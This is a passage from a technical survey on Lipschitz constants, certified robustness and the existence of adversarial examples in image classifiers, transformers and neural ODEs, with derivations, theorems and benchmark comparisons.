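One way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a large network is to measure the slope at many points and take the largest value. The best-known method based on this idea is CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Given a classifier, an input and a radius, CLEVER draws random points within that radius of the input and computes the gradient of the score difference at each. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest gradients in each batch of points and extrapolates to the overall maximum. This gives an estimate of the local Lipschitz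 constant, which CLEVER uses to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Each sample takes one backward pass whatever the architecture, so CLEVER runs on full-size ImageNet classifiers.

The largest gradient in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and may be far below it. The value extrapolated from it may be too high or too low, so a radius based on that value does not guarantee robustness. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore describe the approach as scalable but not guaranteed to give an upper bound.

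The shortfall can be large even in easy cases. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, Scaman and Virmaux also ran simulated annealing, a randomised search for the steepest point. It found a slope of 5.8, whereas the grid search found 17.1, so a radius based on the annealing result would be about three times too large. The problem is worse in high dimensions. In the space of 32-by-32 colour photographs, halving a ball's radius leaves only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume. Uniform samples from the full ball will practically never land in a steep region the size of the smaller one, but an attacker who follows the gradient might.

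Sampled slopes are still useful as lower bounds. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product of norms was 4.5 million and the steepest slope found was 108. From these two numbers, we know only that L lies between them.

A bound that appears proven can contain a similar error. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives too small a value. If each of 32 layer norms is 2.5% too low, their product is less than half the correct value. Gram iteration, which works on the whole matrix instead of a single vector, approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

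### Orthogonal layers

The other approach is to choose the constant before training. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I and preserves every length, so ‖Wx − Wy‖ = ‖x − y‖. Since it stretches no direction more than any other, neighbouring layers can't be misaligned, and the product of norms loses very little. There are three ways to keep W orthogonal during training:

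- A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but usually leaves them slightly off, so the constant is not strictly guaranteed.
- A formula can turn any free parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix, for example W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. In two dimensions this is a rotation, and training can set the angle to any number at all.
- The optimiser can move along the set of orthogonal matrices, by multiplying W by a small rotation at each step.

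Hu and colleagues use the third method for LipNeXt. Each rotation is small, so a few terms of the power series usually approximate the exponential well enough, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

Convolutions are harder. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of ordinary convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and reverses the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

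The activation function also matters, because ReLU sets negative values to zero and so shrinks distances at every layer. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort values in pairs, which keeps all of them, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels.

### The convex potential layer

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues derived a different layer from a differential equation in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022). Their convex potential layer computes

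x − h·Wᵀσ(Wx + b), with h = 2/‖W‖²

where σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU. The vector Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of a function φ, which adds up the antiderivative of σ over all the units. Because σ never decreases, φ is convex. The layer is therefore one Euler step of size h along the flow x′ = −∇φ(x), which runs downhill on a convex potential.

In continuous time, two inputs following this flow can't separate. The gradient of a convex function satisfies (x − y)·(∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y)) ≥ 0, so

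½(‖x − y‖²)′ = −(x − y)·(∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y)) ≤ 0

The one-sided Lipschitz constant is at most 0, so by Grönwall's inequality the gap never grows. The sign is reversed for an attacker using gradient ascent on a convex loss.

A discrete step could overshoot, so the step size needs a limit. Let p = W(x − y) be the difference entering the units and q the difference leaving them. After the step, the squared distance is

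‖x − y‖² − 2h(p·q) + h²‖Wᵀq‖²

The inequality behind LipSDP, qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0, gives ‖q‖² ≤ p·q. Hence ‖Wᵀq‖² ≤ ‖W‖²(p·q), and the new squared distance is at most

‖x − y‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)(p·q)

Since p·q is never negative, the distance can't grow as long as h ≤ 2/‖W‖². The layer uses the largest step that this allows.

For a scalar input x, with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·max(0, x), which equals −|x|. Two inputs with the same sign stay the same distance apart, and two with opposite signs move closer together. If h were 3 instead of 2, the slope for positive x would be −2, and the layer would double the distance between positive inputs.

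The guarantee depends on an accurate ‖W‖. If the computed value of ‖W‖² is 5% too low, the step is too long, and the layer can stretch distances by up to 10.5%. A later variant, SLL, replaces ‖W‖² with a quantity computed directly from the entries of W, so it doesn't need the power method. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) builds the LipSDP condition into the layers, so any choice of the free parameters gives a network that satisfies it.

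### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare networks of this kind on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. AOL uses almost-orthogonal layers, and BRONet (2025) builds orthogonal layers from reflections. In the last two rows, the training data included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
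|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex potential layers | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated images | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated images, reached 52.3% and 40.7%, so most of LipNeXt's gain at this radius was in clean accuracy. A second LipNeXt, trained for an ℓ2 radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet.

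Even the largest radius in the table covers changes of only about 1.9/255 per colour value, well below the usual ℓ∞ budget.

The main rival is randomised smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation s, and the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under the noise, the certified ℓ2 radius is

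(s/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz certificate in disguise. After the transformation Ψ⁻¹, each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s, whatever the underlying classifier.

Smoothing can therefore use any pretrained network, and it certifies far more ImageNet images. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying, and reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further gains in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, of 2.7% at radius 0.75 and 3.8% at radius 1.

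Randomized smoothing takes more computation, and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies of an image to certify it, and for ImageNet its denoiser has 552 million parameters and its classifier 305 million. LipNeXt needs only one forward pass. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* also allows a failure probability of 0.001, and Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is unacceptable where security is critical.

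Deterministic certificates can be wrong in practice, which weakens that argument. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* shows that rounding in the deployed network can invalidate certificates from a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can cause this on ordinary test images at standard radii. The paper proposes keeping the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and separately bounding how far rounding can move the outputs. Brau and colleagues warn that because LipNeXt trains in low precision, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

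Complete verifiers, which decide exactly whether any change within a given distance alters the label, must solve another NP-complete problem for ReLU networks. Adversarial training scales well but doesn't prove that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues report that its best result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images.

### Whether the constraint costs accuracy

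An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet correctly, 19 percentage points more than the best LipNeXt, and it has only a small fraction of the parameters. The Lipschitz constraint is a plausible cause of the gap.

Béthune and colleagues replied in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that the constraint itself does not rule out any classifier. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L sets that constant to 1 without changing the predictions, but it does change the loss.

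Brau and colleagues give the loss that many of these networks use. It subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and then applies cross-entropy. With two classes, no offset and a margin M, the loss pushes the margin up with strength

1/(1 + e^(M/t))

on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a correctly labelled image may have a margin of only 0.34. At t = 1 the strength is still 0.42, so training keeps working to widen that margin, partly at the expense of images it still gets wrong. At t = 0.05 the strength is 0.001, and training concentrates on the errors. A high temperature or a large offset therefore favours wide margins, and with them large certified radii, over clean accuracy.

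The results support this. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but the best certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images. The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have the same architecture and constant, but aiming for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

The loss does not explain the whole gap, though. Dividing by L helps only if the constrained architecture can represent the rescaled network. Brau and colleagues report that the known theorems of this kind cover networks with a single output, not networks that output a list of class scores. Architecture and size matter in practice. On 400 ImageNet classes, with the same target radius, Hu and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% just by making the layers four times as wide. More data also helps, and one study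 that Brau and colleagues cite found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be both correct and certified at radius ε on both of them, even with a perfect loss and unlimited data. This limits certified accuracy but not clean accuracy.

### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, represent text as a list of vectors called tokens. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens, and these dot products make the layer's Lipschitz constant hard to bound.

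Take two tokens that are single numbers, x₁ and x₂, and set every weight matrix to 1. The first output is

(1 − w)x₁ + w·x₂, where w = 1/(1 + e^(x₁² − x₁x₂))

At x₁ = 0, its slope with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4, which is 25.5 when x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 when x₂ = 100. The slope has no upper limit, so no single L works for all inputs. The x₂² term arises because a change in x₁ shifts the weights at a rate proportional to x₂, and the weights then multiply x₂. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

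A finite constant exists if the inputs are bounded. When both tokens lie between −R and R, the slope in the example is at most 1 + 1.5R². Pixel values are bounded, so an image transformer can have a finite constant on real images, but the bound grows with the square of the range. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size, keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but the slope of layer normalisation itself grows without limit as a token's entries become nearly equal.

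Transformers also add each layer's input to its output. If the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, so the bound for 24 such layers is 2^24, or about 17 million. The convex potential layer also adds its input, but its proof bounds the constant of the whole sum by 1, so the bound stays at 1 when layers are stacked.

Several redesigned versions have a finite constant. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, but their bound grows with the length of the text. LipsFormer (2023) uses a scaled cosine similarity, a different normalisation and smaller weights on the residual branches. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) proves that certain 1-Lipschitz transformers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of a query and its context on a closed, bounded domain. The proof does not show that training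 finds such approximations. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Constants in language models

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) constrains the weights throughout training, so the network has a proven bound at every step. A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. At 145 million parameters, a transformer with a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

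A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is valid but useless for certification, since a margin of 10 would give a radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³. It also gives almost no information about the model's actual sensitivity, because the true constant may be hundreds of orders of magnitude lower. The constraints still had a practical benefit, because the models could be trained without layer normalisation and other common stabilising measures.

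*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) assumes a Lipschitz constant without proving that a real language model satisfies it. The paper proposes a method that explores more continuations when the model is uncertain about the next token. Part of its theory requires that the value of the best continuation changes by at most Λ times the change in the next-token distribution, an assumption the paper motivates by analogy with reinforcement learning. Even a proven Λ would not limit the effect of an altered prompt, because Λ concerns changes in probability distributions.

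Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study random changes to prompts, such as typing errors and different formatting. Suppose that part of a model has Lipschitz constant γ and that each of its n inputs changes independently by at most c. For m prompts, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ no output changes by more than

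C + cγ·√(2n·ln(2m/δ))

where C bounds the average shift that the random changes cause. They conclude that a small γ can't ensure robustness if C is large, and they correct the average shift directly. In the ordinary ℓ2 norm, however, the inputs can move by at most c√n in total, so the output can never change by more than γc√n. This limit holds with certainty and is always smaller than the second term of their formula. It also bounds C, so C can't be large when γ is small enough.

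Their correction may still be useful, because nobody has a small proven γ for the seven- to eight-billion-parameter models they tested. The paper notes that some parts of a language model may have no Lipschitz constant, and gives a second formula for them that uses the variance of the output instead.

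## When a gradient trajectory must reach an adversarial example

A Lipschitz constant gives the least distance an attack must travel, but it cannot show that an adversarial example exists. We need a lower bound on the gradient to show that.

### The crossing argument

Take a two-class model that predicts the sign of a score f, and suppose that f(x₀) = a, where a is positive. The attacker lowers the score by gradient flow, without a distance penalty:

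x′(t) = −∇f(x(t)), with x(0) = x₀

With the logistic loss, gradient flow on the loss follows the same path at a different speed.

The input moves at speed ‖∇f‖ and the score falls at rate ‖∇f‖², so each unit of distance travelled lowers the score by ‖∇f‖. Suppose that ‖∇f‖ is at least g everywhere within distance a/g of x₀. After the input has travelled a distance s, the score is at most a − gs, which reaches zero by s = a/g. The input can't stall, because its speed is at least g, and it can't leave the region early, because it is never further from x₀ than the distance it has travelled. The flow therefore crosses the decision boundary. If f has Lipschitz constant L,

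a/L ≤ distance to the nearest adversarial example ≤ a/g

For a linear score, g = L and both bounds are exact.

As an example, let f(x) = 2x₁² + ½x₂² − 3 and x₀ = (1, 2), so that a = 1. The gradient is (4x₁, x₂), which has length 4.47 at x₀. Within 0.31 of x₀, its length stays between 3.23 and 5.71, so the boundary is between 0.175 and 0.31 away. Solving the flow shows that the trajectory crosses the boundary at a distance of 0.246 from x₀, which matches the distance to the nearest boundary point to three decimals.

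We can tighten both bounds if we know g₀, the length of the gradient at x₀, and β, the smoothness constant of f. The lower bound is the certified distance already derived from the gradient of the loss, with a in place of Δ. For the upper bound, the gradient is still at least g₀ − βs long after a distance s, and adding up the fall in the score gives the right-hand side:

(√(g₀² + 2βa) − g₀)/β ≤ distance ≤ (g₀ − √(g₀² − 2βa))/β

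The upper bound requires g₀² ≥ 2βa. In the example, β = 4 and the bounds become 0.205 and 0.252. The upper bound also holds for a single straight step along −∇f(x₀), because the linear approximation has an error of at most ½βs². In the example, a step of length 0.252 takes the score to −0.02.

Without a positive lower bound on the gradient's size, the flow can stall before the score reaches zero. For example, starting from x₀ = 1, the score ½x² + 0.1 falls from 0.6 toward 0.1 and never reaches zero. If a smooth model has no adversarial example within distance R of an input, its gradient must drop to a/R or less somewhere within that distance, where a is the score at the input. A robust model must therefore have places where the gradient is small relative to the starting score.

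For a ReLU network, we must also rule out corners where opposing gradients cancel. For example, the score 1 + |x| has a slope of size 1 everywhere except at its corner, x = 0, but it is never negative.

### Why random weights satisfy the conditions

Consider a linear score w·x with n inputs, each of size about 1, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/n. The input x has length about √n, and w has length about 1. The score is typically about 1, because a random direction in high dimension is almost perpendicular to x. The decision boundary is therefore a distance of about 1 from x. For n = 150,528, that distance is about 0.26% of the input's length.

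*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extended this to deep networks. Its theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with independent Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any fixed nonzero input x₀, gradient flow changes the sign of the output within a distance of order ‖x₀‖/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

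The proof establishes the two conditions of the crossing argument, that the output starts small and that the gradient stays large throughout a ball around x₀. If we scale the input to length √n, the output is random with a typical size of about 1, so it is very unlikely to exceed √(ln n). The gradient condition is harder to prove. The gradient is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns of inactive units set to zero. A random matrix with far more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius c, even after we delete a large share of its columns. With t weight matrices, the gradient therefore has length at least cᵗ if enough units stay active. Moving the input by about √(ln n) can switch off only about ln n of the clearly active units in each layer, so enough units stay active.

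The flow then crosses zero within a distance of √(ln n)/cᵗ. Daniely and Schacham don't discuss corners, but their argument seems to cover a corner where one unit switches. We can treat that unit as partly active there, and the fully active units still keep the gradient large.

The guaranteed distance grows exponentially with depth. If c were ½, a network with five weight matrices and n = 150,528 would have a guaranteed distance of 110, more than a quarter of the input's length of 388. The theorem describes how the distance scales with n, and may guarantee little at a particular size.

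### From gradient flow to a single step

Later papers removed the requirement that layers shrink and showed that the attacker doesn't need to follow the flow. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) found that for smooth activations the output and the gradient are both of order 1, while β is only about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and set a = g₀ = 1 and n = 3,072, the bounds above place the boundary at a distance between 0.99 and 1.01. The network is almost linear over that distance, so one step is enough. They proved a similar result for wide two-layer ReLU networks by bounding the change in the gradient directly.

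*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the single-step result to any fixed depth, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction.

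This result doesn't hold at every depth, however. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a wide enough random ReLU network with at least n³ layers, where n is the input dimension, is likely to give almost the same output for every input of a given length. Its gradient is then too small relative to its output for the decision boundary to be crossed nearby. For a small colour photograph, n³ is about 29 billion layers, so this exception doesn't apply to real networks.

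The distance ‖x‖/√n is also close to the smallest possible for random networks. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) proved a lower bound that matches it, up to logarithmic factors, for infinitely wide networks, including convolutional ones. The paper also showed that the input can probably move a constant fraction of its own length in a direction fixed in advance before the label changes.

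### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks reuse the same few weights at every position in an image, so the entries of their weight matrices are far from independent Gaussians. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional networks, including those with ReLUs, have adversarial examples, but gives no method for finding them. The distance within which it guarantees an adversarial example depends mainly on the number of channels (values stored at each position). For an input with 64 channels and 1,024 positions, this distance is about ‖x‖/8 in the worst case and ‖x‖/64 for a typical input, compared with ‖x‖/√n = ‖x‖/256.

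Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reach the smaller distance. Here n is the full input dimension, positions times channels. Their theorem assumes that

- the network has a fixed number of convolutional layers, followed by one fully connected output, all with independent Gaussian weights,
- the activation is zero at zero and twice continuously differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives, and its slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero,
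- the number of channels grows by at most a constant factor from one layer to the next, and
- every layer, including the input, has at least a constant times log P channels and at most P, where P is the number of positions.

The smoothness condition excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. For any fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, one gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95 if P is large enough. If most entries are not close to zero, that length is of order ‖x‖/√n.

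The paper first sketches the proof for gradient flow. With high probability, the output is at most a, and the gradient at the input has norm at least C and changes by at most C/3 within distance 2a/C of the input. The gradient norm is therefore at least 2C/3 there, so a flow of length 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, enough to cross zero. The full proof shows that a single straight step also crosses zero.

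The hard part is showing that the gradient changes so little. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier decomposition, which reduces one huge matrix to many small ones because a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately. They can then bound how much each small matrix stretches its input. As the number of positions grows, the gradient also spreads over more units, so the units whose slopes change have less influence on it.

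The constants are so large that the theorem doesn't guarantee a small perturbation at ordinary image sizes, though they are probably far from tight. For one convolutional layer with a softplus activation (a smooth ReLU, shifted to pass through zero), the proof allows a step of length up to about 29,000, while an input with 150,528 values of size at most 1 has length at most 388. A colour photograph also has only three channels, probably too few to satisfy the theorem's last assumption.

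### Gradient flow on the weights

Random weights are where training starts, so we also need to know where it ends. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study a different gradient flow. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and 𝓛(θ) the total loss on the training data. Training follows

θ′(t) = −∇𝓛(θ(t))

Here the flow changes the weights while the inputs stay fixed, whereas an attack changes the input to a fixed network. The question is whether the flow leads to a network that a small change to the input can fool.

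The networks here are two-layer ReLU networks trained on m points of length √n with the logistic or exponential loss. Earlier theorems show that once such a network classifies every training point correctly, its weights grow without bound while their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for finding the smallest weights that give every training point a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

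Small weights don't always make a network robust. In one of their examples, there are n training points, each with a single nonzero coordinate equal to √n, and half of them have each label. Two networks both use one hidden unit per training point and give every point a score of exactly 1 or −1:

f(x) = Σ yⱼ·ReLU(2xⱼ·x/n − 1)

h(x) = Σ yⱼ·ReLU(xⱼ·x/n)

where yⱼ is the label of xⱼ. For n = 10,000, the squares of all the weights and biases add up to 20,004 for f and 10,001 for h, so the optimum above favours h.

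In f, each training point is well inside the region where its own unit is active and far from the regions where the other units are active. No change shorter than √n/2 = 50 can flip its label. In h, each training point is on the edge of every other unit's active region. A small move towards all the points with the opposite label activates 5,000 units at once, and each lowers the score a little. The score falls by 0.71 per unit of distance and crosses zero at a distance of 1.41.

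Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. If no two training points overlap much, a robust network exists in which an input change of order √n is needed to flip the output label at any training point. But if m is also small enough and both labels are common, gradient flow leads to a network in which a change of order √(n/m) is enough. The same change, with its sign adjusted to the label, works for every training point. It depends only on the training data, so it also works on any other two-layer network the flow could reach.

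The theorem allows about n training points if they are almost perpendicular to each other, but only about √n, up to a logarithmic factor, if they are random. An extension allows more data, but it limits how many points can score exactly at the margin and guarantees the attack only for those points. In experiments, the same change still flipped almost every label when there were far more training points than input dimensions, and the size of the change needed did not depend on the network's width.

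Training doesn't always favour fragile networks. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a two-unit ReLU network with one input and two training points, −1 and 1. Both gradient flow and gradient descent move the decision boundary towards its ideal position, halfway between the points. But under gradient descent the error usually shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the error left after a thousand steps means training for about a million. They also cite a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks for clustered data if the activation is a polynomial version of ReLU.

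### Evidence from trained networks

A theorem about most random weights doesn't cover the weights that training selects. One way to extend it to trained networks is to assume that training barely moves the weights. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that a single gradient step of order ‖x‖/√n still fools a two-layer ReLU network in this "lazy" regime. The theorem requires a width between n^2.4 and a constant times exp(n^0.24). If that constant were 1, no width would qualify until n reached about 3 million. In their experiments, accuracy under attack rose as they let the weights move further from their random start, which suggests that the result depends on staying near it.

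Measurements on trained networks give some support for the predicted distance. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd handwritten digits, after scaling each image to length 28 so that ‖x‖/√n = 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent changed the networks' classification within a few units of distance. De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained networks and found that training left the distance almost unchanged on MNIST but cut it to roughly a third on CIFAR-10.

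For a photograph, ‖x‖/√n is the root-mean-square pixel value, about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This lies between the average attack distances for the undefended and gradient-penalised CIFAR-10 networks in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*. Those distances differ by a factor of nearly seven, so training matters as well as dimension.

The evidence for near-linearity is weaker. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones, and the advantage of repeated attacks over FGSM suggests that many do not. Adversarial training widens this advantage, since Bubeck and colleagues note that it can make networks fairly robust to one gradient step but not to several. The single-step theorems therefore explain such networks poorly. The crossing argument for gradient flow makes a weaker assumption, because the gradient can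 change direction by any amount as long as its norm stays large enough.

Checking this condition on a trained deep network would require a proven lower bound on the gradient throughout a ball, which is probably as hard as certifying a local Lipschitz constant. Running an attack is easier, since the distance to any adversarial example it finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. The crossing argument is more useful for explaining why attacks succeed so often, though this explanation is much better established for random networks than for trained ones.

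## Models that are themselves dynamical systems

In an attack trajectory, time measures how far the attacker has moved the input, while the model stays fixed. Some models are themselves differential equations, in which time measures progress through the layers or processing steps. For these models, we ask how far the attacker's change to the input has spread by the time the model produces its output.

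### Neural ordinary differential equations

Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which *NODE-AdvGAN* uses to generate attacks, can also serve as part of a classifier. A neural ODE then replaces a stack of layers with

x′(t) = f(x(t)), for t from 0 to T

where f is a trained network. The starting point x(0) is usually a list of features that ordinary layers have computed from the image, and a final layer turns x(T) into class scores. Euler steps of size 1 give xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ), which is a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input.

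Let C be the Lipschitz constant of f. The gap D between two solutions satisfies D′ ≤ CD, so by Grönwall's inequality

‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(CT)‖x(0) − y(0)‖

With C = 5 and T = 1, the bound is a factor of about 148. The flow of f(x) = 5x reaches this bound, but the flow of f(x) = −5x, which has the same C, shrinks the gap.

### The logarithmic norm

The one-sided Lipschitz constant distinguishes these two cases. For a matrix M, it equals the logarithmic norm

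μ(M) = the largest eigenvalue of (M + Mᵀ)/2

If x′ = Mx, then ½(‖x‖²)′ = x·Mx ≤ μ(M)‖x‖², so no solution grows faster than e^(μ(M)t). For a nonlinear f, we replace μ(M) with the largest logarithmic norm of f's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) over all points.

In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025), De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues apply this to x′ = σ(Ax + b), where the activation σ has slopes between 0.1 and 1. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. If δ\* is the largest value of μ(DA) over all such D, the gap grows by at most a factor of e^(δ\*T).

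For example, let A have rows (0, −5) and (5, 0). On its own, A only rotates vectors, so μ(A) = 0. Unequal slopes add some stretching to the rotation, giving δ\* = 2.25. With T = 1, the bound is a factor of 9.5, compared with 148 using the ordinary norm.

Ordinary training does not keep δ\* small. De Marinis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change to A that brings δ\* down to a chosen value δ. An inner loop fixes the size of the change and uses a gradient flow on matrices to find its best direction. An outer loop adjusts the size until δ\* reaches δ. They then freeze the new A and retrain the other weights, which roughly doubles the training time.

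On MNIST, the ordinary and stabilised networks both had 97.7% accuracy on unaltered digits. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell to 14.3% for the ordinary network and 61.9% for the stabilised one. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.006 (about 1.5/255), stabilisation raised accuracy under attack from 32.1% to 47.3%. Another network used the flow behind the convex potential layer, which never increases the distance between two trajectories, but its accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits was only 90.2%.

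The paper chooses δ separately for each attack size, so one network may not achieve all the reported accuracies. It also tests only single-step attacks, and an iterative attack could do much more damage. Its Lipschitz bound covers the whole network, including the layers before the differential equation, and could therefore supply certified radii, but the paper reports only accuracy under attack.

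### TisODE and SODEF

Early work on robustness focused on the geometry of the solutions. Two solutions of x′ = f(x) can't cross if f is Lipschitz, so in one dimension a perturbed solution stays between the solutions that start on either side of it. Yan and colleagues argued in 2020 that this makes neural ODEs more robust than residual networks. They also proposed TisODE, which adds a penalty that pushes the velocity towards zero.

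Neither property limits the gap between solutions enough. The solutions of x′ = 5x never cross, yet the distance between any two grows by a factor of about 148 in one unit of time. In two or more dimensions, solutions can also go around each other. Kang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that f = 0 satisfies both of TisODE's requirements but leaves every perturbation unchanged.

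Their own method, SODEF, tries to place each image's features near a stable rest point, to which the flow returns after a small disturbance. Training adds three penalties at x(0):

- one keeps the velocity small,
- one makes the diagonal entries of the Jacobian negative, and
- one makes each diagonal entry larger in size than the rest of its row combined.

If the last two conditions held everywhere, any two solutions would approach each other in the ℓ∞ norm. The flow would then have at most one rest point, and every image would eventually end up in the same place. Such a classifier needs separate rest points for different classes, and somewhere between them the flow must push solutions apart. The penalties also act only on averages at the training features, so they don't guarantee stability around any particular image.

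Kang and colleagues prove that if the features fill an open region, no continuous f can make almost all of them stable rest points. Points near a stable rest point move toward it, so they can't be rest points themselves.

SODEF keeps the classes apart by fixing the final layer in advance. Each class gets a unit vector, and the vectors point as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two is −1/9.

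Kang and colleagues report that SODEF is more accurate than TisODE under projected gradient descent attacks, by 44.02 percentage points on MNIST, 52.54 on CIFAR-10 and 18.91 on CIFAR-100. The gains calculated from their results tables are slightly smaller for MNIST and CIFAR-10, at 43.43 and 51.79 points. SODEF's accuracy under these attacks was 45.25% on MNIST, 55.59% on CIFAR-10 and 22.35% on CIFAR-100.

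### Ortho-ODE

Purohit (2023), in *Ortho-ODE*, limits the constant C in the Grönwall bound by building the network f from orthogonal convolutions. The Cayley transform produces these from unconstrained weights, since it maps any skew-symmetric matrix S (Sᵀ = −S) to an orthogonal matrix (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹. Orthogonality keeps C at about 1, so the gap grows by at most about a factor of e per unit of time.

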